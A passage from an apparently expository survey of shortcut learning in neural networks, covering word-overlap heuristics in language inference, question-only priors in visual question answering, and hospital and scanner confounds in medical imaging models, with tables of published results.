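MNLI accuracy varied by less than six points across the table, while accuracy on the counterexamples rose from 3.6% to 92.4%. Bandel and colleagues attribute the benefit of size to larger models learning better from rare counterexamples, an ability they trace to pretraining. Comparing BERT with RoBERTa also suggests that pretraining has an effect, because their architectures are so similar.

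Bandel and colleagues measure reliance on the rule by subtracting the last column from the one before it. By this measure, the base version of BERT improved greatly with longer training, from 93.7 to 18.5. But its accuracy where the rule is right fell by 35 points, and the average of the two columns rose only from about 50% to 53%. The model no longer answered "entailment" to almost everything, but it had not learned to tell the two kinds of pair apart. Both RoBERTa models did learn this, as did the large BERT to a lesser degree.

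The improvement is much smaller on another task, recognizing whether two questions mean the same thing. Even after six passes through the training data, the best network, a large transformer called ELECTRA, scored 93.7% where word overlap gave the right answer and 42.0% where it did not. Juneja and colleagues followed individual BERT runs on the same task and found that longer training moved some networks near the boundary into the better cluster, but those in the middle of the worse cluster stayed there. Longer training helps on average but doesn't reliably remove the shortcut.

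### Large language models

A large language model can perform natural-language inference without fine-tuning if its prompt includes a few solved examples. MT-NLG, a language model with 530 billion parameters, scored 52% on HANS without any examples, about chance, and 73% with several. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, stayed near chance regardless of the number of examples. The examples can also introduce misleading cues, and MT-NLG's answers depended on their order and mix of labels.

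The developers of MT-NLG also gave its accuracy on each template, with 32 examples in the prompt and an adjustment for its general preference for one answer. Averaging over the five templates in each group gives:

| Rule | Rule right | Rule wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 64% | 98% |
| Subsequence | 84% | 61% |
| Constituent | 76% | 70% |

The adjustment shifts all the answers in one direction, so comparisons within a column are more reliable than comparisons between columns. The model was nearly perfect on the pairs with rearranged words, which DA, ESIM and most BERT runs had failed on. It was weakest on counterexamples in which the hypothesis appears word for word in the premise. It scored 26% on pairs such as "The professors heard the artist performed" and "The professors heard the artist". People also misread sentences like these, but the pattern suggests that the model still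 followed the subsequence rule to some extent.

Evidence on newer models is less direct. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models tended to be less accurate on metaphor inference datasets with longer sentences and less word overlap between premise and hypothesis. The datasets also differ in other ways, so this correlation doesn't show that the models use overlap as a cue. High scores on HANS would also be hard to interpret, since the test has been public since 2019 and its templates may be in the models' training data.

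Word overlap can still predict the label in new datasets. *SEA-NLI* (2026) introduces an inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures and tests a rule that uses only word overlap, answering "entailment" when it is highest, "contradiction" when it is moderate and "neutral" when it is lowest. Guessing among the three labels would score roughly a third. The rule scored 57% before filtering, 54% on the filtered normal set and 40% on the hard set. Filtering lowered the score only slightly on the normal set, so a model fine-tuned on that set could still learn to use overlap.

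World knowledge may give large language models another cue, one that the networks trained only on MNLI largely lacked. For example, one hypothesis in the datasets that Poliak and colleagues examined is that humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes. A model could recognize this as true and answer "entailment" without checking whether the premise supports it. Poliak and colleagues accept that using such knowledge may count as a form of language understanding, though not the one the task is meant to test. HANS can't detect this shortcut because its sentences, about unnamed doctors and senators, can't be judged true or false from world knowledge. A suitable test would pair the same well-known fact with some premises that imply it and others that don't.

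## Answering visual questions from the question alone

In visual question answering, a model can often guess the answer without looking at the image, just as it can often guess the label in natural-language inference without reading the premise. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) defined the task, in which a model receives an image and a question in ordinary language, such as "What colour is the plate?", and has to answer it. Its dataset had about 250,000 images and 760,000 questions. Most early networks treated the task as classification and chose from a fixed list of a thousand or more frequent answers.

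The core feature is whatever the question asks about in the picture, and the shortcut is the language prior, the link between a question's wording and its usual answer. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) report in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that, in the original dataset, "tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is" and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". Answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" scored 87%, because people wrote the questions while looking at the pictures and rarely asked about a clock tower, for example, unless there was one.

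Suppose that 1,000 training questions begin "What colour is the", and that the answers are "white" for 500, "red" for 300 and "black" for 200. An ordinary test has the same proportions. A redistributed test has 100 white, 300 red and 600 black. Three models would score as follows:

| Model | Ordinary test | Redistributed test |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "white" | 50% | 10% |
| Sees the right colour in 40% of pictures of each colour, otherwise answers "white" | 70% | 46% |
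| Sees the right colour in 70% of pictures of each colour, otherwise errs | 70% | 70% |

The ordinary test can't separate the last two models, although one of them is guessing from the question most of the time.

### Balanced pictures and changed answers

Goyal and colleagues tried to weaken the prior by adding pictures. For each question, they showed a crowd worker 24 images similar to the original and asked for one on which the question still made sense but had a different answer. A model that ignores the picture gives the same answer for both images, so it must get at least one wrong. The resulting dataset, VQA v2, has about 1.1 million image-question pairs. The balance is imperfect because workers found no suitable image for 22% of the questions. For example, a question about a banana's color is hard to balance because few photographs show a banana that isn't yellow.

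Networks trained on the original data lost accuracy on the balanced test. A network given only the question lost 6.8 points, and three networks also given the image, two with attention and one without, lost between 6.1 and 6.8. The added images are hard to tell from the originals, which could explain some of the loss for the networks that use images, but not for the question-only network. After training on the full balanced set, the question-only network still scored 43%, compared with 24% for always answering "yes".

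VQA v2 also had similar answer distributions in training and test, so a prior learned in training still helped. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) therefore rearranged the data in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, creating VQA-CP ("changing priors"). They grouped questions that had the same opening words and the same answer, then put each group into either the training set or the test set. If "white" is the answer to questions beginning "What colour is the" in training, it should not be the answer to such questions in the test. They also made sure that 99% of the content words in the test questions occurred in training.

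| Network | Design | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | recurrent | 43.0% | 16.0% | 27.1 |
| LSTM + CNN | recurrent and convolutional, no attention | 51.6% | 19.7% | 31.9 |
| NMN | modular | 51.6% | 27.5% | 24.2 |
| SAN | attention | 52.0% | 25.0% | 27.1 |
| MCB | attention | 59.7% | 36.3% | 23.4 |

NMN lost about as much accuracy as the other models, even though it assembles a network from specialized modules to suit each question, which ought to make it follow the steps the question requires. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that the recurrent network it also uses to read the question reintroduces the prior. On yes/no questions, NMN, SAN and MCB scored between 38% and 41%, below the roughly 50% that guessing would give, which suggests that they relied on the prior.

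Agrawal and colleagues also designed a network, GVQA, to resist the prior. It removes the opening words of the question before selecting where to look in the image, and it answers yes/no questions by checking whether the thing named is visible. Built on SAN, it scored 31.3% on VQA-CP v2 against SAN's 25.0%. Nearly all the gain came from yes/no questions, where it scored 58.0% against SAN's 38.4%. On questions that were neither yes/no nor about numbers, the two scored within half a point of each other. GVQA was less accurate than SAN on the ordinary VQA v2, at 48.2% against 52.0%.

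### Methods that exploited the test

Over the next two years, many methods raised scores on VQA-CP. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) argued that much of this progress came from how the test was built. For each type of question, answers that are common in training are rare in the test, and vice versa. A method that learns to avoid the common training answers will therefore do well on VQA-CP even if it ignores the picture.

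They showed this with a program that ignores the image and uses only the opening words of the question to identify its type. It then picks an answer at random, favouring those that were rare in training. It scored 83% on yes/no questions and 49% on number questions, better than any published method they compared it with, but almost zero on all other questions. They also blocked the top-scoring answer of an ordinary trained network. Its accuracy on yes/no questions rose from 43% to 82% on the VQA-CP test, and fell from 79% to 44% on questions held out from the training set.

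Two research practices had hidden the problem. VQA-CP had no validation set, so researchers chose their settings by looking at test scores. They also measured ordinary performance by training a new copy of the network on VQA v2, where answers are more balanced and inverting the prior helps less. Teney and colleagues recommend testing the same trained network on both the VQA-CP test set and held-out training questions. They did this with a simple method of their own, which penalizes a network for giving the right answer when the question is paired with a random picture. Accuracy on the VQA-CP test set rose from 38.8% to 55.4%, but accuracy on held-out training questions fell from 64.7% to 54.2%. On the test questions that were hardest to answer with shortcuts, accuracy barely changed (44.0% to 44.2%).

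### Cues that combine words and objects

VQA-CP changes only the link between a question's opening words and its answer. Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, searched the VQA v2 training set for cues of any kind made of words in the question and objects in the image:

1. They listed the words in each question, the objects that a detector found in the image, and the answer.
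2. An algorithm found the combinations that occurred together at least about eight times.
3. They turned each combination into a rule, such as "what" + "sport" + a racket in the image → "tennis", and kept those that were right at least 30% of the time.

This gave about 1.12 million rules, about 90% of which combined words with objects. The tennis rule was right for 98% of the 667 training examples it covered. It fails when someone asks what sport is played on the field in the background and the answer is soccer.

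Their test, VQA-CE (for "counterexamples"), consists of the 63,298 validation questions for which every applicable rule gives the wrong answer. It can be used without retraining on networks trained on the ordinary data.

Si, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, built VQA-VS, a collection of nine shifted test sets that each use a different cue, such as the question type, a keyword, an object in the image, or a combination. For the keyword set, they grouped the test questions by the word most closely linked to the answer, then kept the questions with uncommon answers from the groups where a few answers dominated. The table shows losses relative to ordinary test accuracy for models trained on the same data. For VQA-VS, the shifted figure is the average over the nine sets.

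| Network | Design | Test | Ordinary | Shifted | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAN | attention over image patches | VQA-CE | 55.6% | 26.6% | 29.0 |
| UpDown | attention over detected objects | VQA-CE | 63.5% | 33.9% | 29.6 |
| BLOCK | attention with a more complex way of combining image and question | VQA-CE | 63.9% | 32.9% | 31.0 |
| ViLBERT | pretrained transformer | VQA-CE | 67.8% | 39.2% | 28.5 |
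| UpDown | attention over detected objects | VQA-VS | 65.2% | 46.8% | 18.4 |
| BAN | attention | VQA-VS | 66.3% | 48.5% | 17.8 |
| LXMERT | pretrained transformer | VQA-VS | 72.2% | 53.7% | 18.5 |

The transformers were the most accurate on both kinds of test but lost about as much accuracy as the others. Part of their lead probably comes from pretraining on other image and text data. On the set built around question types, LXMERT lost 35.8 points, more than UpDown (32.8) or BAN (32.6). All three lost nearly as much on the set built around a single object in the image, but the two sets aren't independent, since 79% of the question-type set also appears in the object set.

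Shortcuts explain only part of the drop in accuracy. VQA-CE contains fewer questions with the answers "yes" and "no", which are easier to get right, and rare answers are harder for any network.

Dancette and colleagues found more direct evidence by comparing answers. For some rules, UpDown and ViLBERT gave the rule's answer every time, including when it was wrong. One rule predicts "skateboarding" when the question contains "what", "sport" and "this" and the image contains a skateboard. It applied to 31 validation questions and was wrong for four, but both networks answered "skateboarding" to all 31. The question-only network never gave that answer, so the cue must involve the image. The researchers selected these rules for their high agreement, and each covers only a few questions. Both networks also receive their images as lists of detected objects, which may make them more alike than their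 designs suggest.

Methods that had done well on VQA-CP helped little on these broader tests. Dancette and colleagues applied seven of them to UpDown, and the changes in accuracy on the VQA-CE counterexamples ranged from −1.7 to +0.5 points. In VQA-VS, a method that had raised UpDown's accuracy from 41.6% to 57.6% on VQA-CP lowered its average accuracy over the nine shifted sets by 1.2 points. The method beat plain UpDown only when Si and colleagues used shifted data to choose the best version of the network.

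### Current benchmarks without the pictures

Vision-language models, which combine a large language model with an image encoder, have replaced these networks. They have knowledge from their training text, so they may be able to answer a benchmark's questions without the images even if its answers are balanced. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) separates the effect of this knowledge from that of patterns in the benchmark itself. It reports that GPT-4o, without seeing the images, correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a benchmark that requires a lot of specialist knowledge. Training a text-only model on part of the test questions and testing it on the rest helped little on MMMU, so knowledge and guessing probably explain most of GPT-4o's score. On two benchmarks built from templates, VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, the same kind of training raised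 a text-only model's accuracy by 17.9 and 13.1 points, which shows that these benchmarks contain patterns a model can learn without the images.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) put 4,751 questions to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, without the images. At least one model was right on 46% of them. Five models guessing at random among four options would produce at least one right answer 76% of the time (1 − 0.75⁵). However, about two fifths of the questions were open-ended, where guessing helps much less, and the models may have declined to answer some. The 46% is therefore weak evidence of a language prior.

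Some visual question benchmarks are hard to answer without the image. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), open models answered 40% to 69% of the basic questions correctly with the image and 5% to 9% without it.

### Familiar answers to altered pictures

A model that can answer without the image may still use the image when it has one. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Vision Language Models are Biased* with pictures in which the familiar answer is wrong, such as a puma with five legs or a shoe with four Adidas stripes. Other tasks used flags, chess pieces, game boards, optical illusions and grids with one irregular cell. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" For each question, they specified in advance the answer a model would give if it relied on the familiar version.

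| Model | Company | Correct, altered pictures | Familiar answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 16.0% | 76.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Anthropic | 16.6% | 76.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 13.9% | 76.6% |
| o3 | OpenAI | 18.5% | 74.8% |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 20.3% | 73.7% |

All five models scored 100% on unaltered pictures, but this doesn't show that they can count, since they could have answered from memory. On altered pictures, removing the backgrounds raised average accuracy from 17% to 38% and reduced the share of familiar answers from 76% to 35%. Other wrong answers rose from about 7% to about 27% of the total. The familiar setting therefore accounts for many of the errors, but the models are also poor at counting. People with limited time scored between about 45% and 96%.

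The image encoders are probably not the main problem, because a linear classifier could predict the number of legs from their features with 95% accuracy. Writing the subject's name, such as "Adidas", on the altered picture lowered accuracy by a further 2 to 6 points, which suggests that the answers come from what the language model learned from text. GPT-5 and Grok-4 behaved similarly. All these models date from 2025, so the figures may not hold for their successors.

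Vo and colleagues don't report how often pairs of models agreed, but a minimum follows from their figures. One model gave the familiar answer to 76.6% of the questions and another to 73.7%, so both must have given it to at least 50.3%. That is the lowest minimum for any two models from different companies in the table. Agreement must have been higher on the altered animals, because accuracy averaged 2% and 94% of the wrong answers were the usual number of legs.

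Optical illusions were an exception. The researchers altered classic illusions so that the well-known answer became false. Four models scored between 73% and 92% on the originals but between 5% and 27% on the altered versions, which is consistent with repeating the well-known answer. Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 43% on the originals and 66% on the altered versions, so it gave the well-known answer less than half the time.

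Some of this agreement could come from shared components. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a Llama model that accepts images and a related text-only Llama model gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the text questions that both got wrong. Random choice among the wrong answers would give a third. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI develop their models separately, so agreement among those models more likely comes from text that all of them train on. A model will learn that dogs have four legs from almost any large collection of text.

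## Hospital and scanner markers in medical imaging

In medical imaging, the misleading cue often comes from where and how the image was taken. Hospitals use different scanners, settings and markers, which leave traces in the image. They also treat different patients, so disease rates vary between them. When a developer pools images from several hospitals, a network can therefore identify the hospital from these traces and use it as a shortcut to the diagnosis.

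Suppose a developer collects 1,000 chest X-rays from each of two hospitals. Hospital A treats seriously ill inpatients, and 300 of its X-rays show pneumonia. Hospital B mostly sees outpatients, and only 20 of its X-rays show pneumonia. A rule could ignore the lungs and give every X-ray from A a high pneumonia score and every X-ray from B a low one.

Medical studies usually judge such scores by the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For the hospital rule,

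AUC = ½ · (share of pneumonia cases from A + share of healthy cases from B) = ½ · (300/320 + 980/1,680) ≈ 0.76

A rule that scores X-rays only by hospital gives every patient within a hospital the same score, so its AUC there is 0.5. Accuracy would make the rule look useless, because calling every X-ray from A pneumonia is right for 1,280 of the 2,000 images (64%), while calling none of them pneumonia is right for 84%.

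A network that uses evidence from the lungs can combine it with the hospital cue. Its AUC on the pooled images can then be much higher than its AUC within either hospital, so developers who report only the pooled AUC will overstate how well the network recognizes the disease.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found this pattern in 158,323 chest X-rays. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and 1.0% from a hospital network in Indiana. They fine-tuned DenseNet-121, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, on images from Mount Sinai, the NIH or both, and kept the Indiana images for external testing. The table gives the AUC on new patients.

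| Training images | Mount Sinai | NIH | Mount Sinai and NIH pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Training on both hospitals hardly changed how well the network ranked patients within either one, but its AUC on the pooled test set was 0.931. Ranking patients only by their hospital's average pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861 on that set. At Indiana, the jointly trained network's AUC fell to 0.815, which was still higher than that of either network trained on one hospital. However, Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

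Part of the difference in pneumonia rates came from looser labelling at Mount Sinai than at the other hospitals. Its labelling software counted a case as positive whenever the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays also came from portable scanners, which staff use for patients too unstable to go to the radiology department.

Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from. It was wrong on 12 of 22,062 NIH images and 2 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. One strong clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side, but removing the token would not have hidden the source. The network's last convolutional layer divides each image into 49 regions, and in a sample of NIH images, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the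 NIH with at least 95% certainty.

Training and testing a model at one hospital doesn't rule out shortcuts based on where an image was taken. A network distinguished X-rays from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards and emergency department without an error on 6,254 portable images. The researchers later found that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours. Pneumonia rates also differed, at 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department, so a model could use the department to help predict pneumonia.

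Zech and colleagues then varied the link between hospital and disease. They made five groups of 20,000 patients, each drawn equally from the two hospitals and with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The groups differed only in how the cases were divided between the hospitals. The second column below gives the result of applying the formula for the hospital rule to these rates, and the other two give the trained networks' AUCs.

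| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | Hospital rule alone | Network, both hospitals | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals that supplied its training data. As the rates diverged, it did better on the pooled test set and seemed to do worse in Indiana. The decline in Indiana is less certain because the intervals overlap, but the gains on the pooled test set are clear and can only come from the changed link between hospital and disease. Zech and colleagues tested only one architecture for diagnosis, so we can't tell from their study whether others would respond to the same degree.

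### Hip fractures and matched patients

Researchers can also expose a shortcut without changing the training data, by testing the model on patients chosen so that the cue no longer predicts the disease. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) did this in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, using 23,602 hip X-rays, 3% of which showed a fracture. They passed the images through Inception-v3, a convolutional network pretrained on everyday photographs, and trained classifiers to predict fracture and 19 other variables.

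All 20 classifiers did better than chance. The one for scanner model had an AUC of 1.00 and the one for scanner manufacturer 0.98, while the classifier for fracture, the target, reached only 0.78. The scanner was the largest source of variation between images even before any training on X-rays, which suggests that it was an easy cue to pick up.

The researchers then built smaller test sets, each with 207 fracture images and about as many without fractures. They chose the patients without fractures to resemble those with fractures in more and more respects:

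| What the two groups had in common | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| All of these, plus hospital variables such as scanner and department | 0.52 |

Matching doesn't alter the X-rays, so a classifier that recognized broken bones should still have worked. The classifier's AUC after matching was 0.52, with an interval of 0.46 to 0.58, so it may have had no ability to detect fractures beyond what it inferred from the patient and the hospital. The hospital variables alone predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve the prediction.

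This result does not hold for every fracture detector. Badgeley and colleagues applied the same test to an earlier hip-fracture model by Gale and colleagues, and its AUC was 0.99 on both random and fully matched patients. That dataset had fewer variables to match, so some confounding may remain, but a model that depended on the matched variables would have lost accuracy. The difference may come partly from how well each model could detect the fracture itself. A classifier built on features from everyday photographs may detect differences between scanners much more easily than a thin crack in a bone.

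Using the hospital as a clue can be reasonable for a model that works alone, since a patient's circumstances do affect the chance of a fracture. But a doctor who combines the model's score with other knowledge of the patient may count the same evidence, such as a recent fall, twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image model's prediction with patient data as if the two were independent. The combination reached an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on images and patient data together. The loss is small, but the simulation measured only average performance, and double counting could matter more for individual patients.

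### COVID-19 cases and controls from different sources

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, developers took their positive and negative X-rays from separate collections, so a model could label every image correctly just by recognizing its collection. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a dataset of this kind. It had 408 positive images from a public collection of figures from scientific publications and other online sources, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH.

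They assembled a second dataset from the region of Valencia in Spain, with 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images. The negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, and the two sets dated from different periods, so the comparison was less fair than the shared region and research team made it look.

A DenseNet-121 trained on the first dataset did very well on new images from the same sources but lost about half of its predictive performance on the Spanish images. A network trained on the Spanish data also did much worse on the first dataset than on Spanish images. DeGrave and colleagues considered several explanations besides shortcuts. One was that the publication figures might show more obvious disease than the Spanish images. To test this, they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but performance still dropped.

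They also tried simpler models, in case a large network was especially prone to learning such cues. They trained AlexNet from random weights, and they trained logistic regression, a linear classifier, on features from a DenseNet-121 that had been trained only on ImageNet. Neither reduced the gap between internal and external performance. This is some evidence that the data caused the failure, but the models had much in common. AlexNet and the main model are both convolutional networks, and the logistic regression used features from the same architecture as the main model.

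To find the cues, the researchers mapped the image regions that most influenced the DenseNet-121's answers. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the markers for left and right, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. Because such maps can be hard to interpret, the researchers tested the markers by swapping them between a positive and a negative image. The swap raised the negative image's predicted log-odds of COVID-19 by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million and would raise a predicted probability of 0.01% to about 99%. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only four had a larger effect.

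Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tend to appear in positive images, also raised the predicted odds far more than nearly all random patches did. Both demonstrations use individual images, so they show that the cues can dominate a prediction but not how often this happens.

Some cues are also present in images from other hospitals. In images from the outside source, networks could still recognize a patient's sex and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back. Patient position also differed between positive and negative images in both datasets. These cues could therefore account for part of a model's performance on an external test, and DeGrave and colleagues attribute only a minority of their models' performance to real signs of disease. That estimate is partly a judgement, because they did not measure how much each cue contributed.

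*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a way to check a dataset for shortcuts before training a diagnostic model on it. It uses "detective" networks that each respond to one kind of difference, such as image sharpness or contrast. If a detective can separate the positive from the negative images, the dataset contains that shortcut. The detectives found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. The detectives recognize only certain cues, so a dataset that passes could still contain other shortcuts, such as side markers or patient position.

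### Chest drains and other traces of treatment

Some misleading cues come from medical practice rather than from a particular hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets trapped air escape. Zech and colleagues note that these drains often appear in the NIH images labelled as pneumothorax. A network can learn to detect the drain instead of the less conspicuous collapsed lung. In an emergency department, it might then miss untreated patients, who would benefit most from a diagnosis.

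Testing at another hospital may not reveal that a model relies on chest drains, because doctors there use them too. The test set needs enough untreated patients, and their results should be reported separately. The same problem arises with portable scanners, since very sick patients are more likely to be X-rayed in bed wherever they are treated.

In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) cite evidence that models trained on such data are less accurate for patients without drains. They also cite a study in which models for atelectasis, another form of lung collapse, used heart monitor cables as a cue.

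### Two architectures with the same planted cue

Boland and colleagues' study compared architectures more directly than the others here, although its cues were artificial. The researchers trained ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 to recognize a collapsed lung in chest X-rays and malignant growths in photographs of skin. As a cue, they added either faint noise over the whole image, to imitate the trace of a scanner, or a small square in a fixed or random place, to imitate a tag or device. The cue always matched the label in the training images but was equally common in both classes in the test images.

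| Planted cue | Chest, ResNet-18 | Chest, DenseNet-121 | Skin, ResNet-18 | Skin, DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Square, fixed place | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Square, random place | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

These AUCs are for standard training. A ResNet-18 trained without the cues scored 0.71 to 0.76 on the same chest images and 0.75 to 0.81 on the skin images. Both architectures therefore lost most or all of their ability to rank patients, and their AUCs differed by no more than 0.03 for any cue.

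Boland and colleagues attached small linear classifiers to the layers of each trained network and measured how confident their predictions were, reasoning that an easy shortcut allows confident predictions earlier in the network. In the ResNet-18, noise produced unusually high confidence in the first layers, while the squares did so mainly in later ones. The effect was noticeably weaker in the DenseNet-121.

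The difference depended on the validation set, the images that developers use to decide when to stop training. In the main experiments, the cue was unrelated to the label in the validation images, so training stopped once reliance on the cue began to reduce performance on them. When the validation images had the same bias as the training images, the DenseNet-121 became much more overconfident as well. Boland and colleagues suggest that early stopping, together with the DenseNet-121's larger capacity, had kept it from fully learning the shortcut.

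The explanation based on capacity is doubtful. The DenseNet-121 has many more layers, but Zech and colleagues count about 7 million weights in theirs, while a standard ResNet-18 has about 11 million. The DenseNet-121 showed weaker signs of overconfidence, but it was no safer, since its AUC was as low as the ResNet-18's. The choice of architecture could therefore have misled a developer who used overconfidence to check for shortcuts, and most hospitals would not have an unbiased validation set anyway.

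The ResNet-18 relied on the cue even when it matched the label only some of the time. Boland and colleagues measured how much more often the network detected disease in patients whose images had the expected cue than in those whose images did not. For the fixed square on chest X-rays, the difference was 100 percentage points when the cue always matched the label and 39 points when it matched 75% of the time, compared with 2 points for a network trained without the cue.

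Remedies worked better on local cues than on diffuse ones. CutMix, a common augmentation, replaces part of each training image with a piece of another. On chest X-rays, it raised the ResNet-18's AUC from 0.55 to 0.76 when the cue was a randomly placed square, but only from 0.49 to 0.53 when the cue was noise. If scanner traces behave like this noise, covering up tags and tokens will leave much of the problem.

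The researchers' own method did better. They trained a "teacher" network on a small set of images without the cue, then trained the main network to match both the labels and the teacher's predictions at several layers. With a teacher trained on 20% of the data, the ResNet-18 reached 0.69 with noise and about 0.75 to 0.76 with the squares. The method requires knowing the cue well enough to collect images without it. Performance declined when noise or the fixed square remained in just 5% of the teacher's positive images, but the randomly placed square did little harm even at 15%. Boland and colleagues connect this to Hermann and colleagues' finding that networks favour highly available features.

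*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* states as background that shortcut learning is not confined to particular architectures and that adding data does not necessarily help. The studies here support this for convolutional networks. None of their experiments included a vision transformer, so they don't show how strongly one would rely on a hospital's markers after the same pretraining.

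### Brain scans

Saleknia and Sabokrou report that Wachinger and colleagues identified the source dataset of brain MRI scans with 71.5% accuracy. Harmonization, which adjusts scans to reduce differences between sites, lowered the dataset bias while preserving biological variation between people.

A network may recognize which dataset an image came from without detecting the scanner, because studies also recruit patients of different ages and health. A disease classifier also may not use the source, even if it can be identified. Researchers could check for a shortcut by balancing diagnoses across sites in training, as Zech and colleagues did for pneumonia, or by testing on matched patients.

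Boland and colleagues examined a subtler cue in simulated three-dimensional brain scans. Small changes in the shape of one brain region matched the diagnosis 65% of the time in the training, validation and test data. A small convolutional network trained in the standard way detected the simulated disease significantly more unevenly than one trained without the cue. A cue can therefore bias a classifier even if it looks like ordinary anatomy and predicts the label only moderately well.

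### Patient characteristics

X-rays can also contain cues about the patient. Badgeley and colleagues trained classifiers that predicted sex, age, body mass index, pain and recent falls from hip X-rays better than chance. But matching patients on age and sex hardly changed the AUC for fracture, so those two traits contributed little to the fracture predictions. Being able to predict a trait from an image therefore doesn't show how much a disease model relies on that trait.

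The same caution applies to race, which networks can also detect in medical images. In 2024, Wang, Kuo and colleagues reported that image augmentation made networks worse at detecting race and other demographic traits, and made their diagnoses fairer. This is consistent with disease models using such traits as shortcuts, but augmentation also changes what a network learns about the disease. Earlier, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that chest X-ray models underdiagnosed patients from under-served populations. The models could have used race as a cue, or learned from labels that already missed more disease in those patients. Matching test patients on hospital, age and disease severity would help separate these causes if the labels were accurate for every group.

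## Does pretraining reduce reliance on shortcuts?

Most of the X-ray networks that learned to recognize hospitals had been pretrained on ImageNet, so pretraining doesn't prevent shortcuts. It could still reduce reliance on them in two ways. It may supply the core feature, so that a network can recognize birds or parse sentences before it sees the task data. Or it may help the network learn more from the few training examples in which the shortcut points to the wrong label. If pretraining helps only in the second way, removing those examples should eliminate the benefit.

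### Learning from rare counterexamples

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) tested this on text in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*. They fine-tuned four pretrained transformers on MNLI, trained a model with the BERT-base architecture on the same data from random weights, and measured accuracy on HANS, where guessing scores 50%. They repeated the experiment on a second task, deciding whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. The shifted test for that task, PAWS, contains pairs with nearly the same words in a different order, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?"

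| Network | MNLI | HANS | Quora questions | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, base, random start | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT, base, pretrained | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT, large, pretrained | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa, base, pretrained | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa, large, pretrained | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

Pretraining raised accuracy on HANS by 13 to 27 points but made almost no difference on PAWS.

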